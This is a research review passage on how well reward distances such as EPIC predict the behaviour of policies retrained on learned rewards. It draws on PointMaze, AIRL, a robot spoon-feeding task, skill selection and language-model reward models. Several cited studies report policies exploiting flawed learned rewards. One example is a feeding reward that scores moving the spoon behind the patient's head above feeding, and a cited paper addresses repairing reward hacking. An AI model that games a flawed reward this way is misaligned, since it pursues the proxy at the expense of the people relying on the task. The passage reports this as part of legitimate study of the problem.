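A reward learned in one environment did worse in unseen environments than a copy of the expert's policy, which contradicts the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies. Variety mattered most when the training environments were equally different, since cycling through them removed most of the loss. Actively choosing environments clearly helped further only when some were much more informative than others. Active choice also worked better without the cycling phase that the proof requires.

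In a second test with 100 random mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. It often selected mazes with no solution. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders evenly through the open cells, which shows that those cells all have the same reward.

The tests used small environments and gave the method the expert's exact degree of randomness. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work. They also cite Hao and colleagues (2026), who prove guarantees for transfer from one environment to one specified target, provided the demonstrations cover the situations the agent will meet in the target. Lazzati and Metelli (2025 and 2026) instead accept ambiguity about the true reward and select a reward that is robust to it.

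## Do the distances predict how retrained policies behave after a dynamics change?

A distance is useful for transfer only if the rewards it places near the ground truth also train good policies in a changed environment. Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned several rewards with the wall in one place and measured each reward's distance from the ground truth using only recordings from that maze. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the same maze and with the wall moved. An agent that follows the old route in the second maze runs into the wall, so good behaviour there has to come from the reward.

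### The PointMaze test

Gleave and colleagues used only synthetic data. They trained the regression reward on 10 million moves labelled with the true reward, and the preference reward on comparisons of five-step trajectories totalling 5 million moves. They trained AIRL, which learns from demonstrations, on 100,000 moves by an expert. Because its results vary a lot from run to run, they ran it five times and kept the run with the highest ground-truth return.

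They trained nine policies for each reward with PPO, for a million steps each, and averaged the ground-truth returns. Returns in this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The table gives EPIC distances multiplied by 1,000, computed on mixed recordings of expert and random actions. Mirage is the reward they built to make the distances misleading.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, old wall | Return, moved wall | 95% interval, moved wall |
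|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 | −7.14 to −5.82 |
| Regression | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 | −6.83 to −5.63 |
| Preference comparison | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 | −5.22 to −4.88 |
| AIRL, state only | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 | −22.8 to −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 | −29.8 to −28.0 |
| Mirage | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 | −31.4 to −26.2 |

EPIC separates the rewards that produce good policies from those that don't. Policies trained on the regression and preference rewards do about as well as policies trained on the ground truth, and their EPIC distances are below 60. The other three rewards have distances of about 400 or more, and their policies fail. The correlation with the ground truth is 0.999 for the regression reward, 0.994 for the preference reward, 0.67 for state-only AIRL and −0.60 for state-action AIRL.

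No reward has a distance between 57 and 397, so the test does not show where in that range returns start to fall. An engineer would most need guidance in this range. In Reacher, EPIC did not separate a good learned reward from a bad one within it.

Of the six pairs among the four learned rewards, EPIC correctly ranks the four that contain one good and one bad reward, as well as the pair of AIRL rewards. But it places the regression reward closer to the ground truth than the preference reward, even though policies trained on the preference reward do better after the wall moves. Mirage and the state-only AIRL reward are almost the same distance from the ground truth, but policies trained on them get returns that differ by more than 6 after the move.

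The bigger weakness of the test is that every reward that trained good policies with the wall in its old place also did so after the wall was moved. An engineer who retrained only in the old maze would therefore have predicted the transfer results as well as one who used EPIC. PointMaze contains no reward like the robot's, which mixes up rooms B and C, an error that shows up only when door A is locked.

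The good and bad learned rewards also differ in their training data. Both good rewards were learned from millions of moves labelled with the true reward, while both bad ones were learned from demonstrations using AIRL. The two simpler distances, ERC and NPEC, rank the four learned rewards in the same order as EPIC on the mixed recordings, so these results do not favour EPIC over them.

EPIC does beat one common shortcut, judging a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its two rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the old maze, as good as a policy trained on the ground truth, so an engineer who checked only those policies would have accepted both rewards. Gleave and colleagues think the rewards are reasonable on the moves those policies make but wrong on the different moves that a new policy tries. The EPIC distances reveal the problem without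 any retraining.

They also saved copies of each reward at intervals during learning and compared each copy's distance with the regret of a policy trained on it. The two track each other closely. The regression and preference rewards quickly reach low distance and regret, while the AIRL rewards are slower and less stable. The copies add many points to the comparison, but successive copies of one reward are not independent, and distance and regret will agree to some extent because both start high and fall during learning.

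### The same maze with the opposite result

The state-only AIRL reward failed in this test, but the same kind of reward succeeded in the original experiment by Fu and colleagues, which used the same maze and the same change. In theory it should succeed. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result that AIRL recovers a state-only ground truth up to a constant, and a reward recovered this way would have an EPIC distance of zero from the ground truth. The measured distance was 404, so training had ended far from the optimum that the theory describes.

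The two teams used different software and different policy-training algorithms. Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, an older relative of PPO. Gleave and colleagues used an open-source version of AIRL with PPO, changing only the length of training from its default settings. Either difference could explain the results, and nobody has published EPIC distances for the rewards that transferred. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how the choice of policy-training algorithm inside AIRL affects whether rewards transfer, and proposes a hybrid framework to improve transfer.

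In the original paper, transfer was also only partial on the harder task, the disabled ant. New policies trained on the state-only reward averaged 130 over five runs, against 316 for policies trained on the ground-truth reward. A policy copied from the expert by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) scored −59, and policies trained on rewards from an earlier adversarial method that works on whole trajectories scored −43 to −45.

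State-only rewards also lower performance when the dynamics stay the same. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a reward that could also depend on the action.

### Failures with no change at all

AIRL's rewards failed in PointMaze even with the wall in its original place, so a transfer test partly measures whether a learned reward can train any new policy. McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied this question by itself in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned rewards from preference comparisons made by a simulated person who judges by the ground truth. A policy collected the trajectories for comparison while it trained on the current version of the reward. The researchers then froze the final reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch in the same environment.

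On HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the collecting policy trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. The collecting policy improved with longer training, but the new policies got worse. With 8 million steps, most of the compared trajectories came from a policy that already ran well, so the reward was learned from few examples of the slow, clumsy movement seen earlier in training. They suggest that such a reward guides a new policy poorly because the new policy starts out clumsy.

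A small grid world shows the mechanism more clearly. Two rooms share a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The policy that collected the data rarely leaves that room, so the data include little from the outer one, and a neural network can give some cell there a higher reward than any real one. With a single network as the reward, some new policies did better than the collecting policy, but almost as many earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the collecting one. The new policies were calculated exactly, so a failure of the training algorithm cannot explain the bad results.

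McKinney and colleagues computed EPIC distances in a third environment, a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 10 for reaching the far corner. The distance from the ground truth began to rise once the collecting policy had trained for 400,000 steps, but the returns of new policies stayed level. This fits the theory, since EPIC gives an upper bound on regret but no lower bound. An agent that walks to the corner is unaffected by errors in the reward elsewhere on the grid. Those errors might matter if a wall blocked its path, but the experiment did not test that. The experiment also did not measure distances for HalfCheetah, where retraining failed.

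### A small distance on the wrong transitions

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) compared EPIC distances with the behaviour of retrained policies on tasks that include a robot feeding a patient with a spoon. The dynamics stayed the same here too. They learned rewards from up to 52,326 preference comparisons, tested them on held-out comparisons, and trained a policy on each reward for a million steps.

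The learned feeding reward predicted 97.6% of the held-out comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the ground truth. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicts preferences almost as well as the absolute distance. The learned reward relied on the signed distance, so it is higher for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient.

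Tien and colleagues computed each reward's EPIC distance from the ground-truth reward under two coverage distributions. The first was the data used to learn the reward, which came from switching between expert and random actions. The second was the transitions that occur while a policy trains on the reward.

| Learned reward | Distance on the learning data | Distance on moves from policy training |
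|---|---|---|
| Labels without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels with errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Whole relevant state visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Part of the relevant state hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

Label errors affected fewer than 3% of the comparisons but made the retrained policies much worse. On the learning data, the reward with label errors is closer to the ground truth than the reward without them, so an engineer who trusted this distance would have chosen the worse reward. The order reverses on the moves from policy training. The same reversal happens with a larger network, which did not reliably improve the policies. The differences between the first two rows are small and rest on three seeds with no published confidence intervals.

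When the reward could not depend on part of the relevant state, such as whether food had fallen off the spoon, EPIC correctly indicated a problem on both sets of data. The distance was 0.684 on the learning data, and the retrained policy succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the reward had all the information. This error is large and affects much of the recorded behaviour, whereas the errors EPIC missed occur in states that rarely appear in the recordings.

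These results weaken Gleave and colleagues' advice to use mixed recordings, because EPIC chose wrongly on Tien and colleagues' learning data, which was such a mixture. The second coverage distribution gives better answers, but obtaining it requires training a policy on the learned reward, and by then the retraining test is done. A change in dynamics adds to the problem, because the moves that matter are then those of a policy in the new environment, where nobody has trained one yet.

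### Choosing skills by EPIC distance

The best independent evidence for EPIC comes from a use its inventors did not plan. In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) train robots before giving them a task. During this training, a single policy learns many skills, such as pushing a block left or right, and a numerical code selects which one it performs. A second network learns to score how well a move matches a given code, and that score is the policy's reward. Each code therefore has its own reward function and a policy already trained on it.

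The usual way to choose a code for a task is to try several on the robot and keep the best. Adeniji and colleagues instead look for the code whose reward has the smallest EPIC distance from the task's reward, which requires no trials. They compute the distance on states sampled uniformly from the robot's workspace.

The table gives the task reward that the selected skill earned before any further training, averaged over three seeds.

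| How the skill was selected | Reaching a target | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest EPIC distance, best search method | 95.9 | 80.2 |
| Smallest EPIC distance, random search | 92.5 | 77.6 |
| Ten random skills tried on the robot | 85.0 | 74.3 |
| Ten evenly spaced skills tried on the robot | 97.3 | 72.1 |
| A random skill | 16.7 | 51.5 |

Selecting skills by EPIC distance did about as well as trying them out, or better. Adeniji and colleagues also replaced EPIC with plain L1 and L2 distances between the rewards. The selected skills earned 8.7 and 7.9, against 21.0 with EPIC, and adding an adjustable scale to L1 and L2 made the results worse still. In a simpler planar task, they found a strong negative correlation between a skill's EPIC distance and the task reward it earned. So EPIC's invariance to scale and shaping is useful for learned rewards, at least when the dynamics stay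 the same.

Some of their tasks do change the dynamics. After practice, they put a barrier or a tunnel on the table and had the robot push the block around it through two or three intermediate targets, using one skill selected for each. On the harder barrier task, the best version of the EPIC method earned 88, against 65 for trying out sequences of skills. On the harder tunnel task, it earned 58 against 15. On the easier tasks, trying out sequences earned more than every version of the EPIC method, with 65.5 against at most 57.5 for the barrier and 52.2 against at most 49.1 for the tunnel. This contradicts the paper's claim that its method outperforms trials. The standard errors are as large as 22, and the best search method differed from task to task.

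EPIC's regret bound does not cover this use, because it concerns policies that are optimal in the new environment. A practised skill is at best optimal for its reward on a table without obstacles, so it can fail at the barrier even if its reward is identical to the task's. In these tasks, the route round the obstacle comes from intermediate targets that the researchers placed themselves.

### Rankings in place of distances

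Several recent papers evaluate learned rewards with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient instead of a distance. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* bases the coefficient on Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, and notes that it works with incomplete rankings. The coefficient can use a person's rankings directly, while EPIC needs a numerical ground truth or a stand-in for one.

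*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the coefficient to compare its method, R4, with four others on three simulated robots. R4 scored highest on a walking task (0.72 out of a maximum of 1) and on a task where a humanoid has to stand up (0.63). On a running task it scored 0.60, while the best of the other methods scored 0.88. The trajectories came from the agents' training, so the coefficient measures agreement on behaviour seen in training, as EPIC does on the learning data in the feeding task. It does not measure how a new policy would behave in a changed environment.

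Like ERC, the coefficient can change under potential shaping when trajectories start in different states. Suppose one trajectory starts in X and has a return of 3, and another starts in Y and has a return of 2. Shaping with a potential of 2 at X and 0 elsewhere lowers the first return to 1 and reverses the ranking, although the shaped reward has the same optimal policies.

Language models raise the same questions on a larger scale, since developers train them on learned reward models. Researchers evaluate these reward models with benchmarks, such as one by Lambert and colleagues (2024), cited by Nyanhongo and colleagues, that covers communication, safety and reasoning. High benchmark accuracy has the same limit as high test accuracy in the feeding task. McKinney and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and colleagues that a reward model predicted human preferences less well on the responses it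 scored higher, which are the responses that training moves towards.

EPIC's formula is simple when a reward model scores one complete response to one prompt. The episode then has a single step, so shaping can only add a constant for each prompt. Canonicalising means subtracting the average score of random responses to the same prompt, and the distance measures how well two reward models agree on which responses are better than average. The result depends heavily on where the random responses come from. Random strings of words would be like transitions in which a robot teleports, and a reward model's scores for them would be meaningless.

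### When retraining is a poor yardstick

These comparisons all judge the distances by the returns of retrained policies, but the PointMaze results show that those returns can be misleading. After the wall moved, policies trained on the preference reward earned −5.04 and policies trained on the ground truth earned −6.59, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. No policy can earn more than the best policy for the ground truth, so PPO did not find that policy when it trained on the ground truth. The preference reward was probably easier to learn from. EPIC ranked the regression reward above the preference reward, but policies trained on the preference reward earned more. Because returns partly depend on how easy each reward is to train on, this disagreement does not show which reward is more faithful to the ground truth.

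Random variation between training runs also limits what retraining can test. In the old maze, the regression and preference rewards gave returns of −5.47 and −5.57. Judging by the published intervals, the returns of single training runs vary by about 1.2 for the regression reward and 0.5 for the preference reward. Establishing a difference of 0.1 with the usual confidence would take roughly 700 policies for each reward instead of nine. Retraining at a normal scale can show that a reward is bad, but it cannot check whether a distance ranks two good rewards correctly.

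Tien and colleagues check whether the reward or the training algorithm caused a bad result by scoring two policies with the *learned* reward, one trained on that reward and one trained on the ground truth. If the policy trained on the ground truth scores higher, the training algorithm is at fault, because it failed to find a better policy for the learned reward. If the policy trained on the learned reward scores higher and still behaves badly, the learned reward is at fault. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 and the one trained on the ground truth scored 124, so the learned reward was at fault.

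On HalfCheetah the check gives a different answer for each amount of data.

| Comparisons used to learn the reward | Learned return, policy trained on the learned reward | Learned return, policy trained on the ground truth | True return, policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 |
| 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 2,968 |
| 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 1,237 |

The policy trained on the ground truth has a true return of 3,447. The reward learned from the largest dataset led to the lowest true return, but Tien and colleagues conclude that this reward is more or less right and that more careful training on it would probably have succeeded. The policy trained on it scores only 191 under that reward, while a policy that runs well scores 816. Judging the reward by true return alone would therefore give a false negative, which a direct distance avoids.

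Whether a reward produces good policies can also depend on the amount of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects flawed rewards with feedback. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose simulation, the policies became worse when they trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. The researchers advise training new policies for the same number of steps. This makes a good result more likely, but the result then holds only for that amount of training, and a stronger algorithm might reach the reward's remaining errors sooner.

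Policies retrained in a changed environment can perform well even when the learned reward is wrong. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), the researchers learned a reward by regression on an expert's moves in a small grid world. They analysed which parts of the image affected its output and found that it followed a different rule from the true reward. In a second grid world with two goals, its outputs were far from the true rewards, yet policies trained on the learned and true rewards earned almost identical returns in both worlds. The researchers note that learned rewards can sometimes succeed by luck, and that this one would lead the agent to an object that destroys the goal if the grid contained one.
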